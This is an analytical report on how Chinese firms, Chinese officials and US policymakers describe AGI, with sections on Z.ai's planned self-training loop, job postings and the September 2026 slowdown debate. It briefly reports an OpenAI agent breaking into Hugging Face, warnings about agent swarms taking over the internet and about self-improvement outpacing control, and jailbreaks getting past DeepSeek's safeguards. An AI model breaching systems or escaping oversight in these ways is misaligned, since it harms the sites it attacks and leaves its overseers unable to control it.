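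### Did the scientists shape the Five-Year Plan?

Qian sees the scientists' influence in the wording around AGI in the 15th Five-Year Plan. For example, the plan encourages swarm intelligence, and in a 2025 speech on AGI, Zhang Yaqin had described swarms of agents producing collective intelligence. The plan also pairs general-purpose models with industry models, which resembles the "fusion of generalist and expert" that Zhou had called for in 2024.

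The resemblance is real, but officials had been using similar language for years.

| Date | Speaker or document | What it contained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Beijing city government | "New paths" to general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired AI | Hannas and colleagues |
| March 2024 | Wu Zhaohui, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Exploring general AI "in multiple ways", including embodied AI and distributed group intelligence | Hannas and colleagues |
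| 2024 | Zhou Bowen | Fusion of generalist and expert AI as a path to AGI | Qian |
| March 2025 | Government work report | Embodied AI as an industry of the future | Zheng and colleagues |
| 2025 | Zhang Yaqin | Swarms of agents and collective intelligence | Qian |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, with "explore" for AGI | Qian |

Wu's remark is closer to the plan than either speech Qian cites, because it combines the verb "explore" with embodied and group intelligence. Wu is a scientist and a former vice minister, so it is unclear whether the wording came from the laboratories or the ministries. The drafters could have taken it from him, from Beijing's city government or from unpublished documents.

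Qian's main example of influence is Zheng's lecture to the Politburo. The official readout, in CSET's translation, records that Zheng explained the subject and "put forth suggestions for work", but does not include the suggestions. Officials usually choose lecturers whose views already suit Xi, and they may have chosen Zheng for that reason. The month before he spoke, the government had named embodied AI as an industry to develop. Around the same time, the state magazine Beijing Review (2025) was already contrasting "disembodied" systems such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT with embodied ones.

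Scientists have ways to influence policy. Zheng once served on an expert committee that advised the state on information technology, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded his 2025 paper as part of a strategy study on generative and embodied AI. But scientists who want state money also have a reason to borrow the government's language, and Qian describes them doing so with AI Plus. A draft of the plan that changed after a scientist's advice, or a drafter's account, would be much better evidence of influence than a shared list of terms.

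## How company and government statements differ, and why

Chinese companies and officials differ most on AI that improves itself. On 13 September 2026, Z.ai told investors that it would spend part of a $5 billion fundraising round on a system for training its own successors. Two days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson discussed the dangers of fast-moving AI without mentioning self-improvement. Much of this contrast comes from their different audiences. But a company can also use "AGI" in two senses with the same audience, so audience alone doesn't explain the differences.

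### Five points of comparison

Z.ai sets a much higher standard for AGI than most definitions, which require a system to match one capable person. Zheng Qinkai, one of the company's technical leads, said in June 2026, when it was planning to list its shares in mainland China, "Our mission is to obtain AGI" (RTHK, 2026). Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), issued in August, describes AGI as "the sum total of human intelligence", able to produce original knowledge on a par with the theory of relativity.

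Two weeks later the company used the Chinese term much more loosely. About 15 percent of the September money was for expansion, investments and possible acquisitions. According to am730's *智譜配股兼發可換股債 共籌約393億元* (2026), this spending was partly meant to speed up sales of Z.ai's "tongyong rengong zhineng large models". Z.ai can't yet sell a system that rivals Einstein, so the phrase here must mean its existing general-purpose models.

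The Beijing city government's English website also uses inconsistent terms for Z.ai's models. The municipal government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* calls Z.ai the first listed company centred on "artificial general intelligence (AGI)" models, while Beijing Daily's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* describes the company's business as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" models.

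The table gives one example for each point.

| Point | Companies | National leaders and plans | Ministries and diplomats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word used | "AGI" (Z.ai) | Tongyong rengong zhineng, in one clause of the Five-Year Plan | "AI" (Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry) |
| Purpose of AI | Original knowledge on a par with relativity (Z.ai) | Use by industry, science and public services (AI Plus) | Benefits for all countries (Guo) |
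| Timeline | September funds spent by mid-2028, no date for AGI (Z.ai) | 90 percent adoption by 2030, no date for AGI (AI Plus) | None (Guo) |
| Self-improvement | A "fully self-training" system (Z.ai) | Not mentioned in Xi's July speech | Not mentioned in Guo's September replies |
| Risk named | A model that can't judge its own work (Z.ai) | Abuse and malicious use (Xi) | Loss of control (Guo) |

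The three groups are closest on timelines, because none of them gives a date for AGI. They differ more on risk than the table can show. Z.ai's management told investors in August that the hardest part of full self-training was getting a model to judge itself, stop training at the right time and correct its mistakes, according to Zimubang's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026). Z.ai hopes to solve this as an engineering problem, but a regulator might see the same weakness as a reason not to let the model train itself.

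### One week in September 2026

Z.ai defined "fully self-training" in its announcement on Sunday 13 September. QbitAI's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* reports that the company planned to train its next model in an environment built by the previous one, and that it called this a recursive self-improvement loop. Models would produce training data by playing against one another. Agents would turn real work into practice tasks and write the tests for them, and a model would help speed up the software it runs on. People would still check samples of the data.

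The same money would also pay for the next GLM models and computing infrastructure. Z.ai expected to spend all of it by 30 June 2028, but did not promise a working self-improvement loop by then.

On Monday the Foreign Ministry gave its first reply to the American executives' calls to slow down. Xinhua's English report uses the term "fear-mongering", but the Chinese text in Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) says 散播各种威胁叙事 (sanbo gezhong weixie xushi), "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". The Chinese wording supports the reading that Guo was objecting to warnings about China.

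According to 联合早报, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said he was alarmed by AI's growing ability to improve itself and by a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Guo did not mention either of these reasons.

On Tuesday, Bloomberg asked Guo for more details and raised the danger of biological weapons. Guo replied that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control must improve. Xi had said nearly the same thing in Shanghai in July. Guo also pointed to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had published the day before with an updated classification of risks. He promised to guard against abuse but did not mention biological weapons.

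In the same reply, Guo said that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. This is the closest Guo came to answering the proposal for a slowdown. It implies that an agreement among a few American companies would not be enough, but it leaves open whether China would join a wider one.

On Thursday CNA carried a South China Morning Post report on the five-level paper about recursive self-improvement, and said the paper was published that day. Live Science says the researchers put it online on 10 September. If so, they finished it before Amodei published his essay and before Z.ai announced the results of its fundraising. The coverage put a university and industry paper next to a company's fundraising, which could easily make the two look like parts of one national effort.

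On their own, Z.ai's announcements that week could suggest that a Chinese company had the money for self-improving AI and might finish it by 2028. The Foreign Ministry's reply on Monday, on its own, suggested that Beijing saw the whole debate as an attack on China. Government statements up to Tuesday showed that Beijing publicly accepts loss of control as a risk, but not that a Chinese company was raising money for recursive self-improvement. The headline about a "five-stage plan" could suggest a state programme with a schedule.

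Readers of the Chinese technology press were better informed about the technology. Zimubang reported on Monday that no company dared to claim full self-training and that most of the industry was still testing the idea or had automated only part of the process. But the article did not cover what the government wanted.

### Who each side is talking to

Z.ai needs a great deal of outside money. In the first half of 2026 it spent about 2.1 billion yuan on research and development, more than twice its revenue of 954 million yuan. By QbitAI's count, three share and bond sales in under nine months brought in about HK$75.5 billion after costs. The price of its new shares fell from HK$1,588 in July to HK$714 in September. Z.ai therefore had a strong reason to give investors new grounds for confidence.

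The goal of AGI helps here because it gives shareholders a reason to tolerate losses. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, described short-term benefits as "just scenery along the way" to AGI, in Taibo's English version of remarks he made around the time of the July sale. In its interim results, the company wrote that the commercial value of AGI equals the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the number of tokens that customers use. It then estimated the markets that better models would open up, from $100 billion for chat to $30 trillion in the long run. It warned in brackets that these were rough estimates, that nobody had independently verified them, and that investors should not rely on them too heavily.

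Z.ai was even more open about the value of AGI to its image with investors on the day it listed in Hong Kong. In its press release, *「全球大模型第一股」* (2026), the company says that its five-level road map to AGI may become a "key label" (關鍵標籤) that distinguishes it from ordinary AI companies in the capital markets. Z.ai could still believe in the goal while using it this way.

Companies also use AGI in recruitment. DeepSeek told applicants that humanity was on "the eve of AGI". Talk of AGI seems less necessary for winning foreign developers. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai put it under the name Ox-Alpha on OpenRouter, an American service for switching between models, where it became the most-used model within a week. Users did not know who had made it, so they can't have chosen it because of Z.ai's mission.

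The state's domestic audience is mostly officials and companies that must carry out its policies. A city government can count how many local factories use AI agents and report progress towards the 90 percent target, but it would struggle to report progress towards AGI, especially as the planners have not defined it.

Chinese diplomats also have developing countries in mind. When the United States tightened its controls on chip exports in January 2025, Guo said AI "should not be a game for wealthy nations and individuals", according to Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. The same concern appears in statements unrelated to AI. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, Mao denied that China was "pulling up the ladder" behind it and said it had long built ladders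 for others.

A promise to build superintelligence first would fit badly with this message. Chinese diplomats accuse the United States of trying to monopolise AI, and governments in Africa or South-East Asia might wonder how a Chinese lead would be any different. This gives the ministry a reason to avoid the subject, whatever Chinese leaders privately think about AGI.

### What job advertisements show

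Job advertisements are a useful check on speeches because a company has to describe the work to hire the right person. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) collected advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba for the research group Epoch AI. They used them to work out each company's products, customers, chips and hiring habits, and compared some of the results with those for American laboratories.

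The advertised jobs are much more ordinary than the companies' stated goals. Five of the six companies were hiring people to work on coding or coding agents, five on chatbots that play a character or act as a companion, and three on robotics. The published analysis mentions AGI only in a footnote, about an Alibaba robotics job for which "passion" for AGI was an advantage. Wu and colleagues do not report searching for the term, so other advertisements may include it.

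DeepSeek's job advertisements match what Liang Wenfeng told investors. Of the eight areas that Wu and colleagues checked, DeepSeek was hiring in only two, coding and role-play. It had no openings in robotics or in generating images and video, both of which Liang had said he would leave for later or avoid. Only one of the 47 advertisements was for a sales job, so they don't suggest that the company is turning from research to commerce.

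MiniMax's job advertisements fit its public claims less well. It had published its claims about self-evolving AI three months earlier, but Wu and colleagues found no MiniMax advertisements for jobs in coding or coding agents. They found openings in role-play, video, voice and AI for science. MiniMax may already have had the coding staff it needed, so the lack of advertisements doesn't disprove its claims. But the mix of openings suggests that consumer products, which brought in about 70 percent of its revenue in 2024 and 2025, still strongly influenced its hiring.

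Z.ai was recruiting people to sell to government bodies and state-owned companies, including in energy and finance. These are the kinds of customers that AI Plus encourages to buy AI. Z.ai was also looking for someone to win business from large US companies. Two robotics jobs were in a new unit set up to explore unfamiliar areas of research.

The advertisements also show that the companies still depend on foreign technology. ByteDance wanted one engineer to speed up its models with Nvidia's software and another with experience of Chinese chips. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to train large ones from scratch. They can't be sure because the advertisements don't show how many chips each company has.

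The study has other limits. Its data come from a single day, 23 June 2026, just before DeepSeek announced that it would at least double the size of every department. The data cover vacancies, not existing staff. DeepSeek accounts for only about 3 percent of the postings, so the combined figures show little about it. Sales jobs are hard to compare because ByteDance and Alibaba may leave sales to other parts of their companies.

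Some of the background also soon went out of date. Wu and colleagues attribute Z.ai's emphasis on business sales partly to its 2025 revenue, 73.7 percent of which came from installing models on customers' own systems. That share fell to 13.5 percent in the first half of 2026, as customers paid to use models over the internet instead.

Job advertisements can also serve as publicity. In one, Z.ai boasted of an image model trained entirely on Chinese chips, though that model was probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest models. But companies have less room to exaggerate in a job advertisement than in a speech about the future, because applicants will soon find out whether the job exists as described.

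### AGI as a brand name

Outside the laboratories, many people in China use the term AGI simply to attract attention. In the ChinaTalk article *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian examined "Way to AGI", a collection of guides and articles that AI enthusiasts began in April 2023. The collection runs on a ByteDance platform and had drawn more than 2 million visitors by September 2025.

Almost none of this material is about AGI. Among hundreds of documents, Qian found two that discussed AGI as a concept, both by the same author and mostly about business trends. Of the 129 foreign sources the wiki recommends, Qian counted three that focus explicitly on AGI. Claude did the first sorting of these sources, and Qian checked some of the results. A ranking of AI leaders quotes 26 people, but only two of the quotations mention AGI. Liang talks about AGI more than almost anyone else in China, but even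 his quotation is about open source.

Visitors instead learn how to subscribe to ChatGPT, build a simple chatbot without writing code, and make money from it. Some members use the free material to advertise courses that cost up to 5,000 yuan (about $700). Volunteers tried to keep a database of research papers and a handbook of AI laws from around the world, but both projects lapsed. Qian also describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as "all about bubbles", a joke about the hype.

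The wiki is evidence about hobbyists and job seekers, and it can't show whether Liang or Tang is sincere. It does show that counting uses of the term "AGI" in China would be a poor way to measure belief in AGI, because the count would include both a course on making chatbots and a laboratory trying to automate research.

### Where companies and officials meet

Companies and officials have plenty of direct contact. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, Liang attended a symposium at which Premier Li Qiang asked for opinions on the draft of the government's annual work report. A month later, Liang was among the entrepreneurs at a meeting with Xi. These invitations gave Liang a chance to be heard and showed that the leadership valued DeepSeek, but not that anyone in the leadership adopted Liang's views on AGI, which the 2026 work report did not mention.

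Local governments are often closer to the companies. Local authorities in Beijing co-hosted the Tencent event at which Yao Shunyu called for a long-term AGI organisation. Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) reports that Shanghai's state-backed investors put 1 billion yuan into Z.ai in July 2025. City officials want local companies to succeed, and they can support a company that talks about AGI even if they don't share its expectations.

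National policy helps less directly. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) attributes the rise in Chinese AI shares partly to government measures to spread AI among consumers and to plans for easier stock-market listings. By June, Z.ai's shares had risen about 2,000 percent since January. Government policy had therefore made it easier for Z.ai to raise money for AGI research, although the policy's stated aim was adoption.

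Both sides also borrow each other's language. State-backed laboratories cite AI Plus to justify research on AGI. Z.ai co-hosted a 2025 contest for building AI agents, and the contest's website never mentioned AGI. The organisers said that intelligence should belong to a "community of mankind", which Qian found strikingly similar to the party's slogan about a "community of shared future for mankind".

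Z.ai also sounds like the Foreign Ministry when it sells abroad. In its listing release, it describes helping countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme build "sovereign" models, in the name of shared technology and digital sovereignty. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms* reports that OpenAI named Indonesia and Vietnam as examples and saw the work as a challenge to American technology. OpenAI has an interest in presenting a rival as a threat because it sells similar services to governments, but Z.ai confirms in its own release that the business exists.

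### Do companies tone down their claims?

The cancellation of Ant's share listing in 2020 gave Chinese executives a plausible reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that any company softened a claim about AGI. Better evidence would be a draft that changed at an official's request, or an executive's account of such a request.

The events of September 2026 suggest that companies feel fairly free to discuss self-improvement. Z.ai used the term in a stock exchange filing, where officials would almost certainly see it. Tang wrote about his company's first self-improvement loop on 17 September, two days after Guo stressed the need to prevent loss of control. Tang could have waited if he had thought the subject was politically dangerous.

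Liang's leaked talk allows a rough comparison between DeepSeek's private and public statements. He was more cautious about timing in the talk than DeepSeek was in its public hiring notice, which is the opposite of what we would expect if politics had made the company hold back in public. DeepSeek also says little about the dangers of AGI, but fear of officials doesn't easily explain this, since nobody raised those dangers at the private meeting either.

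Legal risk explains some of the caution in company statements. In its interim results, Z.ai wrote that its agent had "assisted engineers" in speeding up the software that runs its models on Chinese chips, but in September Tang reportedly gave the agent credit for most of the work. Companies can face penalties for misleading shareholders in an official filing, so their lawyers have good reason to prefer the more modest claim.

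Liang was less guarded in private about DeepSeek's access to noncompliant chips. A company would have good reason to leave that out of a public speech, because it could attract the attention of both American and Chinese export officials.

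## What Western policymakers have concluded

American officials have mostly judged China's AGI ambitions by its chips, its models and its alleged copying of American technology, and have seldom cited what Chinese leaders say about AGI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress urged the United States to race to AGI, but its account of Chinese AI policy cited no Chinese statement about AGI. An analyst on the commission's staff examined the Chinese wording in 2026 and concluded that Beijing mainly wanted AI for industry.

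By September 2026, people in Washington were arguing over whether to slow AI development, and both sides gave China as a reason. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a slowdown that kept the American lead, while President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to protect that lead.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter of USCC's annual report that contains the proposal, suggests that the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also suggests that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders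 first.

It is unclear what would count as success. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that did every kind of intellectual work as well as a competent professional might meet the first part of this definition but would fail the second, which is closer to a definition of superintelligence.

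The word "racing" also implies a competitor. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the chapter does not support this claim. Its account of Chinese AI policy relies on the State Council's 2017 plan, the 2021–2025 Five-Year Plan and the "AI+" initiative that Premier Li Qiang announced in March 2024. The commissioners describe the 2017 plan as an effort to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, and they quote Li on using digital technology to transform traditional industries.

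The chapter comes closest to interpreting China's intentions for AI when it describes the country as "positioning itself to capitalize on technological breakthroughs". That description would fit a government that wanted AGI or one that wanted better factory software.

Most of the commission's evidence is about what China could do, and much of it shows China behind. The chapter cites an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. It also quotes Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who said in April 2024 that Chinese firms trailed American ones in AI by at least two years, and Baidu's Robin Li, who complained three months later that China had "too many" large language models, which wasted computing power. About 50 Chinese companies were developing models at the time. A government directing a race to AGI would probably have tried to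 concentrate its scarce chips in fewer companies.

The commissioners also describe how a research institute under China's internet regulator built a chatbot around Xi Jinping's political philosophy. The chatbot drew its answers from a fixed pool of official documents and media. The commissioners saw it as a sign that the party wanted to experiment with central control over AI "as a strategic asset". They may be right, but a chatbot restricted to official texts is not a step towards AGI.

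The commission could have found better evidence. By November 2024 the Politburo and Beijing's city government had both called for developing tongyong rengong zhineng, and Liang Wenfeng had named AGI as DeepSeek's goal. These statements were at least relevant to AGI, though none would have proved that China was racing.

A supporter of the proposal could reply that it never depended on Chinese intentions. Helberg also told Reuters that countries that first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. On that view, the United States should want AGI first whether or not anyone else is trying to build it. The chapter also cites Project 596, the state programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, as a precedent for a Chinese crash programme for AGI. These arguments support being prepared, but they don't show that a race had begun. An American programme announced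 as a race might persuade Chinese leaders to start one.

### Where the commission did interpret Chinese words

The commissioners paid closer attention to Chinese wording on military AI. In a position paper for the United Nations in December 2021, China asked all countries not to use AI to seek "absolute military advantage", but did not rule out "legitimate national defense capabilities". The commissioners thought this exception could suggest that Beijing envisaged using AI-enabled weapons to defend its "core interests", including in a forcible unification with Taiwan. This inference is reasonable, cautiously worded and based on a specific phrase. The chapter has no comparable analysis of a Chinese phrase about AGI.

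They were also sceptical of Chinese promises on safety. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, China agreed with the European Union, the United States and 26 other countries on a common approach to identifying and reducing AI risks. Later that month Xi and President Biden agreed to hold talks on the risks of advanced systems, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the following May. The commission calls this "surface-level engagement", because China had made few firm commitments on military uses.

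The British government and the EU evidently thought a joint text with China was worth having, but they could sign one without deciding whether China was trying to build AGI. Britain could have invited China because it feared China was racing to build AGI, or because people use Chinese companies' models.

### A different conclusion in 2026

In March 2026 the commission published *Two Loops*, a staff paper that describes Chinese strategy very differently. Luong (2026) writes that China has its own theory of how a country comes to lead in AI, "not through a single breakthrough model but through ubiquitous adoption and iteration". Ngor Luong, now a senior policy analyst at the commission, gave it written testimony for the 2024 report while working at CSET. The paper repeats the 2024 definition of AGI and does not withdraw the call for an AGI programme.

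The first of Luong's two loops is digital. A Chinese company releases an open-weight model, other developers adapt it, and Chinese laboratories learn from the results. Developers had made more than 100,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by the end of 2025. The second loop is in the physical economy. At a factory in Guangdong, AI helped inspect products using data from high-definition cameras. Repair rates fell by 20 percent, which saved more than 1 million yuan a year. Data from such factories can improve the next model, which can do more of the work and so produce more data.

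American export controls mainly restrict the chips that companies need to train the largest models. A small model that checks circuit boards for scratches needs far less computing power. Luong therefore thinks the controls could work as intended and still leave China with a growing advantage in industry.

Luong also separates AGI from "general AI", the paper's translation of tongyong rengong zhineng. According to a footnote, the Chinese term "does not equate the capabilities of such systems to human intelligence", although they might match people in some or all areas. Luong associates general AI with goals such as higher productivity in manufacturing. The footnote cites a 2022 study by William Hannas and colleagues, but Hannas treats the Chinese and English terms as interchangeable, so he doesn't seem to share Luong's conclusion.

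The distinction between general AI and AGI creates a problem later in the paper. Luong quotes the clause in the draft 15th Five-Year Plan about exploring pathways for "general artificial intelligence", then presents embodied AI as a route to AGI that China's policy framework "explicitly supports". The clause shows official support for a route to AGI only if the two terms mean the same thing, and in that case China wants more than productive factories.

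Luong also writes that the plan "effectively cements" the physical loop as national strategy. The plan does include a promise to use high-value applications to improve models, which is a loop of this kind. But its only promise on AGI is to "explore", which is weak evidence of a strategy for reaching AGI through factories.

The evidence is stronger for the digital loop than for the physical one. Chinese models made up seven of the ten most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025. The Guangdong factory shows that AI can save money on inspections, but not that the data made any model more capable in general. Luong acknowledges obstacles, including strict data laws and the state of China's good data, which Tang Jie of Z.ai complained was "fragmented and scattered". China planned to lead through adoption, but Microsoft estimated AI adoption there at 16.3 percent in the second half of 2025, against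 28.3 percent in the United States. Microsoft's data for China were less complete.

Luong leaves open whether China chose this approach or was forced into it. That is hard to settle because, by the paper's figures, Chinese companies work with far less computing power and investment. The American company xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. If Chinese companies concentrate on cheap, useful models because they lack chips, they might behave more like American laboratories once they had enough, but more chips would change less if they prefer this approach.

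### DeepSeek and Alibaba's road map

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. The next day Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president "America Must Win the AI War". A linked letter warned of surging Chinese capabilities. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a years-long campaign by Wang and other technology executives. The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

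The American responses to DeepSeek that Luong describes mainly concerned the quality, price and security of its models. With R1, a Chinese laboratory had come close to the best American models despite the chip controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found DeepSeek's open models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan described open models as critical to American leadership in innovation.

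All of these responses would have made sense whether DeepSeek was trying to build AGI or only a cheap chatbot. Officials did not need to know the company's goal to decide whether government staff could safely use its model.

At Alibaba's conference in September 2025, a huge video screen showed the words "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". Ten days later, NBC News reported in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) that some people in the United States were taking notice, and described the event as a sign of a shift in China's approach. The experts it consulted included Helen Toner of CSET. CSET summarised the story as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications while the United States works at the frontier.

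That common view was already wrong about companies such as DeepSeek. But Americans could learn much less from the road map about the Chinese government, whose AI Plus policy of a month earlier had set no target for AGI. A policymaker who concluded from the speech by Alibaba's Eddie Wu that China had changed course would have mistaken the company's plan for the government's.

### Anthropic's case for keeping China behind

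Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it competes with Chinese companies that offer cheaper models. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, Semafor reported. He warned, among other dangers, that autocratic states might use AI for repression. His proposed remedies included limits on chip exports to China, safety research and transparency rules.

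Anthropic developed the argument in May in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. In the first scenario, American policymakers tighten controls on chips, disrupt Chinese companies' attempts to distil American models, and speed up AI adoption in democracies. By 2028 the democracies have a commanding lead. In the second, policymakers fail to do these things and the Chinese Communist Party is competitive near the frontier.

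The Decoder reports that the lead in the first scenario would be 12 to 24 months. In the second, the Chinese government expands AI-powered surveillance, and Huawei's data centres win customers abroad with cheaper models that are good enough. Anthropic also warned that a close race would weaken safety standards. It pointed out that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations. It also said that one version of DeepSeek's R1 had complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when testers used common tricks to bypass its safeguards.

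These scenarios depend on what Chinese companies could build and how the party would use it. They would be just as worrying if no Chinese leader had ever mentioned AGI. The safety figures are relevant to the risks of a close race, but they describe companies' practices, so they are poor evidence of what the leadership wants.

Anthropic published the paper on 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing and while Congress was debating export controls. The timing suggests that Anthropic meant it to influence both. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, a researcher who studies Chinese AI accused the company of treating its beliefs about China as doctrine.

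### The September 2026 dispute

In his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He was also worried that recursive self-improvement could outpace efforts to understand and control AI. He asked companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

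Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. But he also said that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Under his proposal, democratic governments would coordinate safety standards among themselves and negotiate with "authoritarian powers".

Continued limits on chip sales are central to this plan. If American companies were 12 months ahead, they could pause for six months and still be six months ahead, as long as Chinese companies did not speed up. If the limits failed and the gap shrank to three months, the same pause would put Chinese companies ahead.

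Amodei therefore assumes that China would keep building more capable models during an American slowdown, that its government would misuse a lead, and that it would still negotiate. The passages that reporters quoted support these assumptions by describing China as autocratic and technically advanced, but cite no Chinese statements. Some recent Chinese statements were relevant to whether China would negotiate. Xi said in July that AI must always be under human control. Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA* reported that he also proposed a global pact on AI governance at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi. These remarks suggest that China would discuss rules, but not that it would accept a slower pace or a permanent American lead. The Foreign Ministry's complaint about "fear-mongering" did not make China's position on this clear either.

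Trump answered on 13 September, during a trip to Ireland. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters, adding that he wanted to keep it that way and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The slogan implies that both countries are competing for the same prize, but does not define it. A country could win by building AGI first, by selling the most popular models or by using AI in the most factories, and China's AI Plus policy is mainly about the last of these.

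Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United States was leading "by a lot". A large lead would normally make a short slowdown less risky, but Trump also called the danger "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world. His position is consistent, because even a safe slowdown has no benefit if there is no danger. He did accept that some regulation was needed.

Trump also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for opposition to AI and data centres, and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". His post, printed in Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*, contains no evidence of what anyone in China thought. Americans who oppose data centres have their own reasons, such as higher electricity bills.

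Other critics of the slowdown based their arguments less on China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. Sacks said companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down without asking anyone's permission. Jensen Huang thought the risks were overblown. His company, Nvidia, designs the leading AI chips and would lose business if companies trained fewer large models.

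### What Bessent told different audiences

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had made the strongest claims about China before the dispute began. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart, he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." If China pulled away, he said, "then nothing else would matter", including the American defence budget.

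Bessent's warning assumes that a lead in AI would be decisive and very hard to reverse. That might be true of a system that could improve itself rapidly, but less obviously of a better chatbot, and Bessent did not specify which he meant. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, a Bloomberg report, suggests that he was trying to persuade Americans who did not want large data centres near their homes.

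Bessent similarly told the House Financial Services Committee that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he cited American superiority in chips and the copying of American models as evidence. He also told the committee that he managed the relationship with China on AI.

In that role Bessent was more conciliatory. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. The following Sunday he spent 12 hours with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. According to the Greek news site Reporter, citing an interview with CNBC, they considered the incident channel that the American government announced after the summit. Bessent hoped it would help the two governments agree on the most important risks, such as non-state groups using AI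 for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and uncontrolled agents.

The two positions are compatible, since rivals can both fear a terrorist with a biological weapon. But someone who heard only the Breitbart speech would have expected no cooperation. Readers in Beijing would have as much trouble working out American intentions from one speech as Americans have working out China's.

### Words, chips and alleged copying

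Few of these conclusions rest on Chinese statements about AGI or superintelligence. The table lists the main evidence that each person or organisation gave.

| Date | Who | Conclusion about China | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | USCC | A rival that the United States should beat to AGI | Industrial plans, chips, models and military purchases |
| October 2025 | NBC News | Its approach to AI may be shifting | Alibaba's road map to superintelligence |
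| March 2026 | Luong | It seeks to lead through industrial use | Policy documents, scientists' views, model downloads and factories |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | It could be close to the frontier by 2028 | Access to chips and distillation |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Dangerous if ahead, but necessary for a global slowdown | Form of government and technical ability |
| September 2026 | Trump | It gains if the United States holds back | The American lead |
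| September 2026 | Bessent | Its victory would be decisive, but it shares some risks | Chips and distillation |
| September 2026 | FBI, NSA and CISA | Its companies copied American models | Their use of those models |

The accusation of copying became more important in 2026. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) alleged that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were among companies that had "extracted billions of tokens" from American models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. They said the companies had potentially acted "with Chinese government awareness". Bessent told the House committee that "distill" was "a polite scientific word for steal".

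Even if the accusation is entirely correct, officials in Beijing might have known what the companies were doing without having ordered it or connected it with AGI. The agencies also qualified the accusation with the word "potentially".

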